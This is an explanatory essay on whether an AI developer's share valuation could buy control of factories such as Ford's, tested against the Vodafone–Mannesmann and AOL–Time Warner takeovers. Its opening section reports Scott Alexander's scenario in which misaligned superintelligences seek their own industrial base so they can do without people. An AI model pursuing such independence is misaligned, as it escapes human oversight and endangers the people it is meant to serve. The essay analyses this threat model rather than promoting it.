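# Can an AI company's market value buy control of physical industry?

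## The claim, and the steps between a share price and a factory

In a takeover, a buyer acquires enough of a company's shares to decide who runs it. The buyer can pay in cash or in its own shares, so a company with highly valued shares can in principle buy a business with far more workers, buildings and machines than it has itself. This matters to the debate about advanced artificial intelligence because AI runs in data centres, but much of what it might do in the world would require factories. If AI developers are already rich enough to buy those factories, there is one less obstacle between software and physical power.

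Scott Alexander, an American blogger who co-wrote AI 2027 (a scenario in which AI overtakes human ability within a few years), thinks it is gone or nearly gone. He argued this in 2025 in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

### Alexander's argument

Alexander pictures the first superintelligences, AI systems well beyond human ability, in their data centres in a world that is otherwise unchanged. Whatever their goals, they want to automate the economy fast. Well-intentioned ones want to cure cancer and produce plenty. Misaligned ones, meaning systems with goals that their developers did not intend, want an industrial base of their own, so that they can do without people. Either kind would probably begin with humanoid robots, automated biology labs and 3D printers, and to get these it would ask for money, government support and factories. (Talent it already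 has.)

He expects all three requests to succeed. He thinks investors will accept a stake in a superintelligence, and governments will help because a rival such as China may be close behind and because an AI can learn persuasion like any other skill. He calls success with the factories "maybe overdetermined" and says of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, "If they wanted to buy out Ford, they could do it tomorrow." His evidence is that in 2025 OpenAI had a higher market value than all American car companies except Tesla combined.

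Alexander's doubts are about speed. His historical model is Willow Run, the wartime plant where Ford was finishing a bomber an hour three years after the government asked for it. AI 2027 shortens those three years to one for a superintelligence. He admits he is sceptical of this, though he says he can object only on "vague heuristics" and that his co-authors have done the research. He expresses no doubt about the acquisition itself, although the early part of the story depends on it, since he grants that the AIs might at first have to use existing car factories and human workers.

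Alexander says "overdetermined" because he thinks there are several ways to gain control of factories. A manufacturer might accept a contract, for example, or a government might pressure it. Showing that OpenAI could not buy Ford would therefore not refute his argument. But the valuation is the only evidence he gives for this step, and it supports the step only if a high share price can be turned into control of a factory.

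### Whose wealth a valuation is

A share is a part of a company's ownership. It normally carries a vote in electing the board of directors, who appoint the managers, and a claim on any dividends the board decides to pay. A company's market value, or market capitalisation, is its latest share price multiplied by its number of shares. For a company not listed on a stock exchange, people use the share price from its latest private funding round.

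OpenAI's spring 2026 round shows how little money has to change hands to set a company's market value. In February, *Scaling AI for everyone* (OpenAI, 2026) announced the first $110 billion of new investment, at a value of $730 billion before the new money. The total had reached $122 billion by the time the round closed, which brought the company's value to the $852 billion reported in *OpenAI is now valued at $852 billion* (Jones, 2026). The new investors had bought about 14% of the company. Nobody had paid $730 billion for the other 86%; that figure came from multiplying the existing shares by the price the new investors paid. Wealth like this, most of which no one has sold at the quoted price, is called paper wealth.

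An AI company's market value belongs to its shareholders, not to the company. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held about $167 billion of shares and rights to shares at the end of 2025 and gave away about $41 million in grants that year. OpenAI's managers cannot spend the foundation's shares on a car plant. They can use the company's valuation in four ways.

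An AI company can issue new shares and give them to the owners of whatever it wants to buy. The company pays no cash in an all-stock deal, but its existing shareholders are diluted, meaning each owns a smaller percentage of the company.

An AI company can sell new shares for cash. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did this in November 2026, in the largest stock-market debut on record. Anthropic (2026) reported raising about $91.6 billion from the public offering and another $26.0 billion from a private sale to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Some earlier shareholders also sold about $2 billion of their own shares in the offering, but the company got none of that money. The $117.6 billion it raised, before fees, was only about 7% of its market value at the end of the first day's trading. The later rise in the share price made shareholders richer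 but brought the company no more cash. Much of the cash it raised is already needed for computing. Cirrone and Chu (2026), in *Anthropic’s $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills*, estimate that the public offering covers roughly one year of computing costs, and contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel come due for years after that.

An AI company can borrow, and a high valuation helps because lenders can see that the company could sell shares if it ran short of money. But lenders want interest and repayment in cash, so they look mainly at its income and at assets they could seize.

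AI companies can also sign contracts on the strength of their prospects. A supplier builds a data centre or production line because it believes the customer will be able to pay, and the supplier usually keeps ownership of what it builds. OpenAI has made the largest such commitments, with more than $665 billion for chips and data centres by July 2026, according to a figure from The Information repeated in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026).

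### The valuations in December 2026

OpenAI still has no market price. On 6 November 2026, Deutscher reported, investors wired it $11 billion in a round at $1.25 trillion, with up to $9 billion more to follow. That $11 billion bought less than 1% of the company but set the valuation of the whole. *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had at first wanted $1.4 trillion. Private bargaining therefore lowered the valuation by $150 billion, about three times what Ford is worth. The company plans to list its shares in 2027. The Information's *OpenAI's Next Round* noted that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had ruled out 2026.

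Anthropic's shares have had a market price since 19 November, but published figures for the company's market value conflict. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) gives $1.75 trillion at the first day's close, when the share price was $97.17. *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026), a Chinese market bulletin from 每日经济新闻, gives $1.57 trillion in early trading on 3 December, when the price reached $118.86. Since the price rose while the reported value fell, both values can be right only if the two outlets counted different numbers of shares. Dividing value by price gives about 18 billion shares for the ABC News figure and 13 billion for the 每日经济新闻 figure.

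The same split appeared before the listing. *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (The Straits Times, 2026) put the company's valuation in the planned offer at up to $1.02 trillion, and *Anthropic's IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (Dina, 2026) put it at $1.4 trillion. The larger share count probably includes shares that Anthropic has promised to employees and others but has not yet issued. On that count, the company is worth about $2.1 trillion at the 3 December price.

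SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, also has a market price. It was worth $2.1 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in June 2026, and ABC News reported that its value was closer to $1.95 trillion by 19 November. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026) gives a share price of $127.44 on 27 November, about 12% lower than thirty days earlier.

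### The price of Ford

Jones's spring 2026 comparison put OpenAI's value at $852 billion and Ford's at $46 billion. A buyer who wants a whole company has to offer more than the market price, because most shareholders willing to sell at that price would already have sold. The extra is called the control premium. A common rule of thumb is 30%, which brings the price of Ford to $59.8 billion.

Suppose OpenAI buys Ford entirely with new shares. Let *V* be OpenAI's value and *P* the price of Ford. If OpenAI has *N* shares, each is worth *V*/*N*, so it must issue *P* ÷ (*V*/*N*) new ones. Ford's shareholders then own a fraction of OpenAI equal to the new shares divided by the enlarged total, which simplifies to *P*/(*V* + *P*). With *P* = 59.8 and *V* = 852, they own 6.6%.

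Ford's market value had changed to $48.6 billion by 29 October 2026, at $12.38 a share, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Ford Stock Climbs 5% After Q3 Earnings Filing* (2026). The price with the premium is now about $63.2 billion.

| Buyer | Value of buyer | Kind of figure | Price of Ford | Share going to Ford's holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, spring 2026 | $852bn | private round | $59.8bn | 6.6% |
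| OpenAI, November 2026 | $1.25tn | private round | $63.2bn | 4.8% |
| Anthropic, 3 December 2026 | $1.57tn (lower count) | market price | $63.2bn | 3.9% |
| SpaceX, 19 November 2026 | about $1.95tn | market price | $63.2bn | 3.1% |

Alexander is right about size, and more clearly so than when he wrote. Even if OpenAI's spring valuation were cut in half, Ford's holders would still get only about 12%. Anthropic could even pay in cash instead of shares, since it raised nearly twice the price of Ford in November, if it had no other use for the money.

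The arithmetic depends on a dollar of OpenAI shares being worth as much as a dollar in cash. Deutscher puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of the third quarter at $50 billion. Ford took in $49.5 billion in that one quarter, according to 金融界's *大宗商品成本逆风加码至 25 亿美元，福特汽车(F.US) Q3 核心利润仍逆势微升4%，上调全年指引下限* (2026). Investors value OpenAI at about 26 times as much as Ford because of what they expect it to earn later, and a Ford shareholder who accepts OpenAI shares has to expect the same.

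A Ford shareholder who doubted OpenAI's valuation would want to sell the OpenAI shares at once, but they don't trade on an exchange. OpenAI also couldn't issue the shares immediately. American securities law requires a company to register new shares, with full accounts, before offering them to another company's public shareholders, so OpenAI would have to disclose much of what a listing requires to buy Ford with shares.

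Anthropic's shares do trade, which exposes a different trouble. Imagine that Anthropic had agreed on its first day to pay $63.2 billion for Ford in shares, at the opening price of $111.50. The following week the shares touched $73.85, by the account in AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). At that price the payment would have been worth $42 billion, less than Ford's market value before any offer. (A week later it would have been worth more than the original $63.2 billion. A seller may not enjoy the ride either way.)

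### What comes with the shares

Whoever buys a company's shares also takes on its debts, so bankers prefer enterprise value, which is market value plus debt minus cash. Ford's *Debt and Commitments* note shows $8.0 billion of interest paid in 2025, but $6.7 billion of that was on the debt of Ford Credit, the arm that lends to car buyers and dealers. That debt is used to fund loans that customers are paying back, so adding it to the price of the factories would be a mistake.

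Ford's manufacturing side paid $1.3 billion in interest. At a rate of 5 or 6%, that implies debts of between $21 billion and $26 billion, and Ford held $25.3 billion of cash at the end of September 2026, by 金融界's figures. The debt and cash roughly cancel, so the price in the table still holds as long as the new owner leaves the cash in the business, where Ford needs it for wages and parts. Ford Credit is a bigger concern because it depends on lenders willing to fund it cheaply, and they might reconsider if its parent belonged to an AI developer with hundreds of billions of dollars in future bills.

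A bidder could win over most of Ford's ordinary shareholders and still lose the vote, because the Ford family's Class B shares carry far more votes than their number suggests. In April 2026 Ford had 3,913.8 million common shares and 70.9 million Class B shares, according to its *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026), so Class B shares were less than 2% of the total.

In an American merger, the target's directors negotiate the terms before the shareholders vote on them. If the directors turn a bidder away, it can attempt a hostile takeover by offering to buy shares directly from the holders. The directors have a well-tried defence, the "poison pill", which lets every other shareholder buy new shares at a discount once the bidder's stake passes a set level. They may also think the price is too low. Ford's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026) put the common stock alone at $54.1 billion, at $13.80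 a share, so an offer based on the spring price of $46 billion would have given holders a premium of only about 10% over a price they remembered well.

A bidder that gets past all of this has formal control, the legal right to appoint Ford's managers and decide what its plants are used for. It has working control only if the people and suppliers the plants depend on carry out its decisions. Ford has about 169,000 employees, and about 56,300 of them belong to the United Auto Workers union, according to Morningstar's *Ford Motor Co*. Because the buyer acquires the shares and Ford remains the employer, the union contract stays in force, and the new owner will negotiate the next one with the same union.

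Buying a manufacturer does not include buying its suppliers. In autumn 2025 a fire at an aluminium plant run by Novelis, a supplier Ford does not own, disrupted production of the F-150 pickup and Ford's large SUVs (Fortune, 2025). A new owner of Ford would have faced the same shortage, even with a trillion-dollar valuation. Ford (2025) expected the damage to cut that year's adjusted operating profit by $1.5–2.0 billion, against a company-wide forecast of $6.0–6.5 billion.

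### The questions for each case

The Ford example is hypothetical, but companies have tried nearly every part of it for real. Four questions apply to each attempt.

Whether the seller will accept the payment depends on what the seller thinks the buyer's shares will be worth later, and on whether the buyer can turn them into cash without driving the price down.

The deal depends on whether the state allows it. Alexander assumes a government eager to help, but The Straits Times reported in November 2026 that investors feared closer scrutiny of AI, particularly data-centre construction, after the Democrats' large gains in the midterm elections.

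Evidence on whether the organisation will obey its owner has to come from what managers, workers and suppliers did after a purchase, when the owner gave an order they disliked.

The assets may not suit the new job. A plant that earns money from pickups may be worth little to a buyer who wants to make robots, and converting it stops the income from pickups. A factory can lose its purpose even within one industry. In the second quarter of 2026, Ford took a $3.6 billion charge, most of it non-cash, on its exit from BlueOval SK, a joint venture to make batteries for Ford's electric cars (Ford, 2026).

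## Vodafone and Mannesmann: a hostile takeover paid in shares

In February 2000 Vodafone, a British mobile-phone company, took over the German group Mannesmann and paid entirely in new Vodafone shares. Mannesmann had started in 1890 as a maker of seamless steel tubes and still made them, along with hydraulic equipment, plastics machinery and car parts. It had about ten times as many employees as Vodafone, and its managers fought the bid for three months. This is the strongest case for Alexander's argument that a high share price can buy control of factories, because Vodafone relied mainly on its high valuation and succeeded despite the managers' opposition.

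### Two telecoms companies, one with factories

At the end of 1999 Mannesmann had 130,860 employees and annual sales of €23.3 billion, according to Salzgitter AG's *What did the Mannesmann Group look like before the Vodafone take-over?* The engineering and car-parts businesses had 89,832 of the employees and just over half of the sales. But Mannesmann had also built one of Germany's first private mobile networks in the 1990s, which earned most of its profit. Eurofound reports that in 1998 telecommunications had 12% of the staff and 68% of the earnings, while the tube works had 2% of the earnings.

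Investors priced Mannesmann as a telecoms company. *An Emerging Market for Corporate Control?* (Höpner and Jackson, 2001) reports that its shares rose from €34 in 1996 to about €300 in February 2000. In October 1999, before Vodafone made any offer, chief executive Klaus Esser had announced that he would float the engineering and car-parts businesses as a separate company.

Vodafone already owned about a third of Mannesmann's German mobile network, a stake it had gained by buying the American company AirTouch earlier that year. On 20 October Mannesmann agreed to buy Orange, one of Vodafone's competitors in Britain, for some €30 billion, and it too was paying partly in shares. The purchase meant that Vodafone's German partner would soon compete with it in its home market.

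### The price

Vodafone made its first offer privately on 14 November. The exchange ratio in that offer comes from Höpner and Jackson, and the other two figures come from Euromoney's *Vodafone’s takeover of Mannesmann*, a magazine account based on interviews with both sides' bankers. The later terms are in three Vodafone AirTouch notices to the stock exchange: *Intended Offer to Mannesmann Shareholders* (1999), *Mannesmann Offer Document Details* (1999) and *Agreement on Terms for a Merger with Mannesmann* (2000).

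| Date | Vodafone shares per Mannesmann share | Value per Mannesmann share | Mannesmann holders' part of the combined company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 November 1999 (private) | 43.7 | €203 | 42% |
| 19 November 1999 (hostile) | 53.7 | €240 | 47.2% |
| 23 December 1999 (formal offer) | 53.7 | €266.4 | 47.2% |
| 3 February 2000 (agreed) | 58.9646 | €350.5 | 49.5% |

The hostile offer valued Mannesmann at €124 billion, and the agreed offer eleven weeks later valued it at €181.4 billion. A buyer paying cash would have had to find another €57 billion. Vodafone raised the exchange ratio by only 10%, and most of the rest of the increase came from its own share price, which rose from 285 to 368.5 pence. The bid itself probably helped raise the value of the shares Vodafone was paying with. Euromoney describes how the fight drew investors' attention to the growth of mobile phones and pushed up the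 whole sector.

The takeover still heavily diluted Vodafone's existing shareholders. On 21 October, before the bid, Mannesmann made up 36% of the two companies' combined market value, by Vodafone AirTouch's reckoning. Its shareholders ended up with 49.5% of the combined company. In the formula used for Ford, *P*/(*V* + *P*), the price *P* rose from 56% of Vodafone's value to 98%, a premium of about 74% measured in Vodafone shares, compared with the 30% assumed for Ford. Even with a 74% premium, Ford's shareholders would get only about 6% of OpenAI at its November 2026 valuation.

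### How the offer worked

After Esser refused the private offer, Vodafone's chief executive, Chris Gent, announced that he would make a better one directly to Mannesmann's shareholders. They would receive 53.7 Vodafone shares for each Mannesmann share they handed in by the deadline, if enough other shareholders did the same.

That condition protects the bidder from paying for 30% of a company and then finding that it cannot appoint anyone. Vodafone AirTouch's *Revised Offer for Mannesmann* (2000) set the threshold at just over 50%. Vodafone also needed its own shareholders' permission to issue so many new shares, which they gave by an overwhelming vote.

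Once acceptances pass the threshold, the bidder must complete the exchange, and the remaining shareholders have a strong reason to accept, since otherwise they remain a minority in a company someone else controls. Holders of 60.3% of Mannesmann's shares had accepted by 9 February, according to Vodafone AirTouch's *Offer for Mannesmann Now Wholly Unconditional* (2000). The figure had reached 98.62% by the end of March, according to the company's *Final Results of Offer for Mannesmann* (2000).

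Owning the shares did not quite give Vodafone formal control. In a large German company, the shareholders and employees elect a supervisory board, which appoints the managers, and removing the shareholders' representatives early takes 75% of the votes cast. Mannesmann's articles also limited any single holder to 5% of the votes, however many shares it had. A 1998 law was due to cancel such limits in mid-2000, but until then Vodafone might have owned most of Mannesmann and cast only 5% of the votes. Esser's eventual consent was therefore valuable to Vodafone, because as part of the settlement he agreed to call a shareholders' meeting to remove the limit.

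### Why Mannesmann lost

Mannesmann's ownership was unusual for a German company. Foreigners held more than 60% of the shares, and American and British investors alone held 40%. The only large shareholder was Hutchison Whampoa, a Hong Kong conglomerate that had received about 10% in exchange for its stake in Orange. Höpner and Jackson estimate that loyal shareholders held perhaps 15%. The rest belonged mostly to funds with small stakes and no reason to care who ran the company, as long as the price was good.

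Many German institutions sold their Mannesmann shares before the bid was decided, as it drove up the price. Euromoney estimated that arbitrageurs (traders who buy a target's shares to profit from the completion of the deal) built up a stake of about 10%. The works council appealed to employees, who owned at most 7.5%, to keep their shares, but a German business magazine reported that many had sold.

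Other groups that might have resisted did little. German banks had traditionally helped companies resist hostile takeovers, but by 1999 they wanted to earn fees from advising on mergers. About 500 office workers walked out as a warning, but the unions had already supported separating the industrial businesses from telecoms, because telecoms was absorbing the group's money. A union member told Höpner and Jackson that "we had to fight for every hammer in the classical businesses". Politicians complained about hostile takeovers but did not stop this one. Esser never disputed that the decision belonged to the shareholders alone.

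Competition authorities would not let Vodafone own two British mobile networks, so it would have to sell Orange. Mannesmann's lawyers argued that a new owner could order such a sale only under a special contract, which required a 75% vote and a cash offer to every remaining minority shareholder. That offer could have cost up to €60 billion and removed the appeal of paying in shares. Legal experts disagreed about whether the contract was necessary, and investors seem not to have worried much, since there were plenty of buyers for mobile networks. The European Commission required the sale (Gregson, 2000, *Vodafone/Mannesmann merger gets initial OK from EU*), and France Télécom bought Orange for €48 billion.

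Esser's best hope was a "white knight", a friendlier partner whose deal shareholders might prefer. He negotiated with Vivendi, a French conglomerate with phone, media and water businesses. Vivendi wanted 36% of the merged company and Mannesmann offered 34%. The talks stalled on this and a few other points, and on 30 January Vivendi announced an internet venture with Vodafone instead. By then Vodafone's offer was also harder for Esser to oppose, because he had named €350 as the fair value of a Mannesmann share in December and the rise in Vodafone's shares had taken the offer almost exactly to that price. He telephoned Gent on 2 February.

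The two sides had spent half a billion euros on lawyers and publicity, according to Deutsche Welle. Esser received about €30 million when he left, which led to breach-of-trust allegations and, after years in court, a settlement.

### What became of the factories

Vodafone promised in the settlement to float the engineering and car-parts businesses, as Mannesmann had planned. Ten weeks later it sold the businesses, grouped under a new holding company called Atecs, to Siemens and Bosch, two German industrial groups. They outbid the steelmaker ThyssenKrupp, which had offered €8.75 billion according to CNNfn's *Thyssen bids for Atecs* (2000). Analysts had expected a flotation to value Atecs at between €9 billion and €11 billion.

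The winning bid was worth €9.6 billion, including €2.8 billion of pensions and other debts that the buyers took over. Vodafone AirTouch's *Mannesmann Sells Stake in Atecs Mannesmann to Siemens and Bosch* (2000) lists the rest as €3.1 billion on completion for just over half of the shares and up to €3.8 billion for the remaining shares by the end of 2003. According to the American competition regulator, the FTC (2001), Siemens kept four of the five divisions and leased Bosch the right to operate the fifth, the hydraulics maker Rexroth.

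These businesses employed more than two-thirds of Mannesmann's workers, but Siemens and Bosch paid at most €6.9 billion for the shares, less than 4% of what Vodafone had paid for the whole group, so the factories were cheap for a company with Vodafone's valuation. The sale also shows an indirect way to turn share value into cash. Vodafone paid for Mannesmann in shares and, as Höpner and Jackson point out, demanded cash for the parts it did not want.

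The tube works, where Mannesmann began, sold for even less. Salzgitter, a German steelmaker, paid a symbolic one Deutschmark. Mannesmann had first spent about €260 million buying out minority owners and putting more money into the business, according to Vodafone AirTouch (2000), so it in effect paid Salzgitter to take the works.

The works were worth much more to Salzgitter. The tube business lost only €1.5 million in its first quarter of ownership, and Salzgitter AG's *Geschäftsbericht 2000* describes trading as much better than expected at the time of the purchase agreement, helped by high oil prices that had raised demand for pipes. The same accounts show €345 million of new "negative goodwill", the amount by which the net assets a company acquires exceed the price it pays. A year later, Deutsche Welle's *Expansion in Tubes Pays Off for Salzgitter* (2001) reported that the group's nine-month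 profit had doubled, with tubes still improving while its steel business had slipped to break-even.

Vodafone used its shares to buy legal title to dozens of plants, but within months it passed them on to companies that already knew how to run them, so nobody learned whether a phone company could get its orders carried out in a tube mill. The little evidence on working control comes from the head office and the phone businesses, and it is not encouraging. Five members of the old management board left within months. Of 440 white-collar management staff, about 170 remained when Höpner and Jackson wrote. Morale was low at Arcor, the German fixed-line business, and competitors were hiring its people away.

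Vodafone had agreed to keep Mannesmann's fixed-line businesses but sold the Italian one, Infostrada, for about €11 billion. The unions had accepted the merger because of such promises, which they had no means of enforcing.

### Who paid for the bubble

Telecoms shares began to fall soon after the deal. By 17 February 2000 Vodafone's price was 322.5 pence, according to Vodafone AirTouch's *Offer For Mannesmann Convertible Bonds* (2000). The 58.9646 shares that had been worth €350.5 two weeks earlier were then worth about €310. Six years later the price was 113.75 pence, according to The Independent's *Vodafone shocks investors with £28bn goodwill write-down*. A Mannesmann holder who had kept the Vodafone shares had lost 69% of their agreed value, not counting dividends.

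Vodafone's accounts took longer to reflect the fall in value. When a company pays more for a business than its identifiable assets are worth, it records the excess as goodwill, which it must write down if the business turns out to be worth less. Vodafone wrote £4 billion off Arcor in the year to March 2002, a year of record losses described in The Independent's *Vodafone rings up biggest-ever British loss of £13.5bn*. Vodafone's *Annual Report for the year ended 31 March 2006* (2006) recorded a much larger charge of £23.5 billion, of which £19.4 billion related to Germany and £3.6 billion to Italy, where Vodafone had acquired Mannesmann's mobile network. Another £8.1 billion for the same two countries followed in November 2006, as Accountancy Age's *Asset write-down scuppers Vodafone’s profits* reported. The Arcor, German and Italian write-downs total about £35 billion, nearly a third of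 the £110 billion at which The Independent put the purchase.

None of these write-downs cost Vodafone any cash. If it had borrowed €181 billion to buy Mannesmann, it would have had to repay the debt from a business worth far less. Because it paid in shares, the former Mannesmann holders who kept them bore about half of the fall. Paying in shares therefore helps a buyer whose shares may be overpriced, and gives sellers good reason to be careful. AOL's purchase of Time Warner, announced in January 2000, has become the standard example of this risk.

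### Why Mannesmann's holders said yes

Mannesmann's shareholders had less reason for caution than Ford's would have. In September 1999 Mannesmann traded at 56 times earnings and Vodafone at 54 times. Shareholders were exchanging one expensive telecoms share for another, so they would lose either way if the sector crashed. Many British funds already owned Vodafone. Some investors feared that a failed bid would bring both share prices down, so accepting looked safer.

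A Ford shareholder who accepted OpenAI shares would be trading a modestly valued carmaker for a company valued on profits it has yet to earn. If AI valuations then fell by two-thirds, as Vodafone's shares did, Ford might still be making pickups at a profit, and its former shareholders would have been better off keeping their shares. They could reasonably ask for cash or a much larger premium, and OpenAI's valuation is high enough to cover a larger premium. But Mannesmann's shareholders never faced this choice, so their acceptance is weak evidence that a manufacturer's owners would agree to such a deal.

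### Defences that Mannesmann lacked

German law at the time ruled out several defences that are common in the United States. The best known is the poison pill. Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $10 each and a hostile bidder buys 20 of them, enough to trigger the pill. Every other shareholder can then buy one new share at $5 for each share they own. If they all do, the company has 180 shares and is worth $1,400, or $7.78 a share. The bidder's stake falls from 20% to 11%, and the shares it bought for $200 are worth about $156, so bidders almost never trigger a pill deliberately.

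The directors can cancel a poison pill, so a determined bidder tries to get the shareholders to elect new directors who will cancel it. If the board is staggered, only a third of the directors come up for election each year, so the bidder has to win at two annual meetings, which can take more than a year. This delay is a problem for a bidder paying in shares as volatile as Anthropic's, since few sellers would treat an exchange ratio as a firm price for that long.

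Special voting shares like the Ford family's can stop a hostile bid, but Mannesmann had no owner with comparable power. Its 5% voting limit was about to lapse, and an offer worth more than twice the October share price gave shareholders a strong reason to help remove the limit.

Companies that make a hostile bid seem to succeed often. Euromoney states that bidders usually win unless a white knight appears, but gives no figures. Höpner and Jackson cite a count of 17 German cases between 1988 and 1996 in which a company built up a hostile stake in another. The targets fought off only three, two of them with the help of the competition authority. In those cases the buyers quietly bought large blocks of shares, whereas Vodafone made a public offer. Bidders also choose targets they expect to beat, so these results are weak evidence of a bidder's chances against a manufacturer picked for its factories.

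Open takeover attempts are rare. Höpner and Jackson report that only 23 of the 500 largest American companies received an offer to buy out their shareholders between 1990 and 1996, and at most six of those offers were hostile. In Germany, 57 of the 100 largest companies had a majority owner in 1998, and only 23 looked highly vulnerable to a hostile takeover. An AI company that wanted factories in general could look for one of the vulnerable companies. If it needed a particular plant, it might well find that the owner was a family or a government that could refuse to sell.

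### The law after Mannesmann

Germany had no takeover statute in 1999, only a voluntary code that let a bidder pay wholly in shares and raise its offer midway. The European Union had been trying for years to agree on common rules, but a draft failed in the European Parliament in 2001 on a tied vote of 273 to 273. It would have required managers to get their shareholders' approval before resisting a bid. Germany had withdrawn its support shortly before the vote. Opponents, among them the chairman of Volkswagen, argued that the draft would leave German companies defenceless against bids from American companies, whose own managers could use poison pills, and from companies in European countries where the state could veto a takeover.

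Germany's Takeover Act came into force in January 2002. It lets managers take defensive measures if the supervisory board agrees, and shareholders can authorise such measures up to 18 months ahead by a 75% vote. The EU adopted a directive in 2004, but it lets each country decide whether managers must stay neutral.

The German act also requires a bidder for control of a listed German company to offer cash or liquid shares that trade on a regulated market in the European Economic Area. Vodafone's London shares would have met that test in 2000. OpenAI's unlisted shares would not, and Anthropic would need a European listing as well as its American one before it could make a share offer like Vodafone's for a German manufacturer.

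## AOL and Time Warner: when the shares used to pay are overpriced

On 10 January 2000, about three weeks before Mannesmann gave in to Vodafone, America Online (AOL) agreed to buy Time Warner. This deal looks more like OpenAI buying Ford than Vodafone's does. AOL sold internet access and had only recently begun to make a profit. Time Warner owned the Warner Bros. film studio, CNN, *Time* magazine and a cable network with more than 13 million subscribers. AOL paid in shares, and within three years their price had fallen by four-fifths.

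### The terms

Just before the merger was announced, investors valued AOL at about $163 billion and Time Warner at $83 billion (Johnson, 2000, *That's AOL folks…*). Yet Time Warner was expected to supply roughly 70% of the combined profits, and it also had most of the revenue. Even in 2002, the AOL business took in only $9 billion (The Register, 2003) of the combined company's $41.1 billion in revenue (Isidore, 2003, *AOL loses $44.9 billion*).

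Time Warner's shareholders received 1.5 shares in the new company for each share they held, and AOL's received one. This gave AOL's shareholders 55% and Time Warner's 45%. On market values alone, Time Warner's would have had 34%. Their chief executive, Gerald Levin, had to fight hard for the difference, according to Next TV's *The Big One*. It amounts to a premium of about 61%. (Johnson values the offer at $164.75 billion, which would make the premium nearly 100%, but that figure probably includes shares promised to employees, which the $83 billion leaves out.)

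The companies had fixed the exchange ratio at 1.5 in advance, so Time Warner's shareholders had no protection if AOL's shares fell before the deal closed. Regulators took a year to approve the deal. By then the payment was worth $99 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times (2003), or $106 billion, according to CBS News.

### The loss of $99 billion

The merged company, AOL Time Warner, lost $98.7 billion in 2002, according to Knowledge at Wharton. It was the largest annual loss an American company had ever reported. The whole loss came from two write-downs, $54.2 billion early in the year and $45.5 billion in the last quarter. The analyst Chuck Hill told Isidore that the write-downs showed "AOL used its highly inflated stock to purchase hard assets".

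The write-downs took no cash out of AOL Time Warner, but they brought its net worth close to the minimum its banks required. The company had $27.4 billion of long-term debt and had to keep a net worth of at least $50 billion. After the second write-down its net worth was $52.8 billion, and it was renegotiating the loans.

AOL's shares stood at $73.75 the day before the announcement, according to *Market Valuation and Merger Waves* (Rhodes-Kropf and Viswanathan, 2004). They closed at $13.96 just before the company published its 2002 results, according to Isidore's figures, which meant a loss of 81% for an AOL shareholder who had held on.

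AOL's shareholders probably still did better than they would have done without Time Warner. AOL Time Warner's *Amendment # 1 to Form 10-Q* lists about 4.46 billion shares, which were worth $62 billion at $13.96 each. If former AOL shareholders still had roughly 55% of them, their part was worth $34 billion. They would have been better off alone only if AOL had been worth more than $34 billion, which was about 19 times its operating earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. Those earnings had just fallen by 22% to $1.8 billion, and AOL was losing American subscribers. It is hard to believe that investors would have paid so much for it in January 2003.

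### Who ran the company

AOL's managers gained less from the merger than its shareholders did. The merger agreement described the deal as a "merger of equals", and AWN's *AOL & Time Warner Merge Into New Media Giant* (2000) reported that each side would name half of the board. Levin became chief executive. AOL's founder, Steve Case, became chairman and said he would focus on policy, technology, investments and philanthropy. Richard Parsons of Time Warner and Bob Pittman of AOL shared the job of chief operating officer, and AOL's finance chief kept that role in the new company, according to Digital Broadcasting (2000).

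By January 2003 Parsons, who had been Time Warner's president before AOL bought it, was chief executive of the combined company. Case had announced that he would resign as chairman in May, and the board had voted to give Parsons that post too.

The 55% majority was little help to Case because it belonged to AOL's former shareholders, who could vote as they liked and had just lost most of their money. In the terms used for Ford, those shareholders gained a majority of the votes in a much larger business, but AOL's managers never gained working control of it and soon lost the posts they had started with.

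### How an overpriced buyer gains

Shleifer and Vishny (2003), in *Stock market driven acquisitions*, built a theory of mergers around buyers like AOL. They assume that investors sometimes misprice companies and that managers know it. A manager whose company's shares are overpriced can expect them to fall eventually. If the manager first uses some shares to buy a less overpriced company, the existing shareholders gain a claim on assets that should hold their value better.

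Suppose a buyer is really worth 100 but investors price it at 200, while a target is correctly priced at 100. In an all-stock deal without a premium, the target's shareholders get 100/(200 + 100), or a third of the combined company. If the merger creates no value, the combined company is really worth 200, so the target's shareholders gave up 100 for a stake worth 66.7. The buyer's original shareholders now hold 133.3, and their gain of 33.3 equals the target shareholders' loss.

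A premium reduces the gain but has to be very large to remove it.

| Premium | Part going to target's holders | Real worth of that part | Gain to buyer's holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 33.3% | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| 30% | 39.4% | 78.8 | 21.2 |
| 64% | 45% | 90 | 10 |
| 100% | 50% | 100 | 0 |

AOL and Time Warner fit the example quite well, since AOL's market value was almost exactly twice Time Warner's and Time Warner's shareholders got 45% of the merged company. If AOL was really worth half its market value and Time Warner was fairly priced, Levin's bargaining prevented more than two-thirds of the loss his shareholders would otherwise have taken. If AOL was worth only a quarter of its market value, Time Warner's shareholders still lost heavily.

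Shleifer and Vishny's general formula for the gain to the buyer's shareholders is *qK*(1 − *P*/*S*). *K* is how much capital the target has, *q* is what each unit of capital is really worth, *P* is the price the buyer pays per unit, and *S* is the price investors put on each unit of the merged company. In the example without a premium, *K* is 100, *q* and *P* are 1, and *S* is 1.5, which again gives 33.3. The buyer gains whenever *P* is below *S*, so it benefits from any story, true or not, that raises *S* by making investors enthusiastic about the merger.

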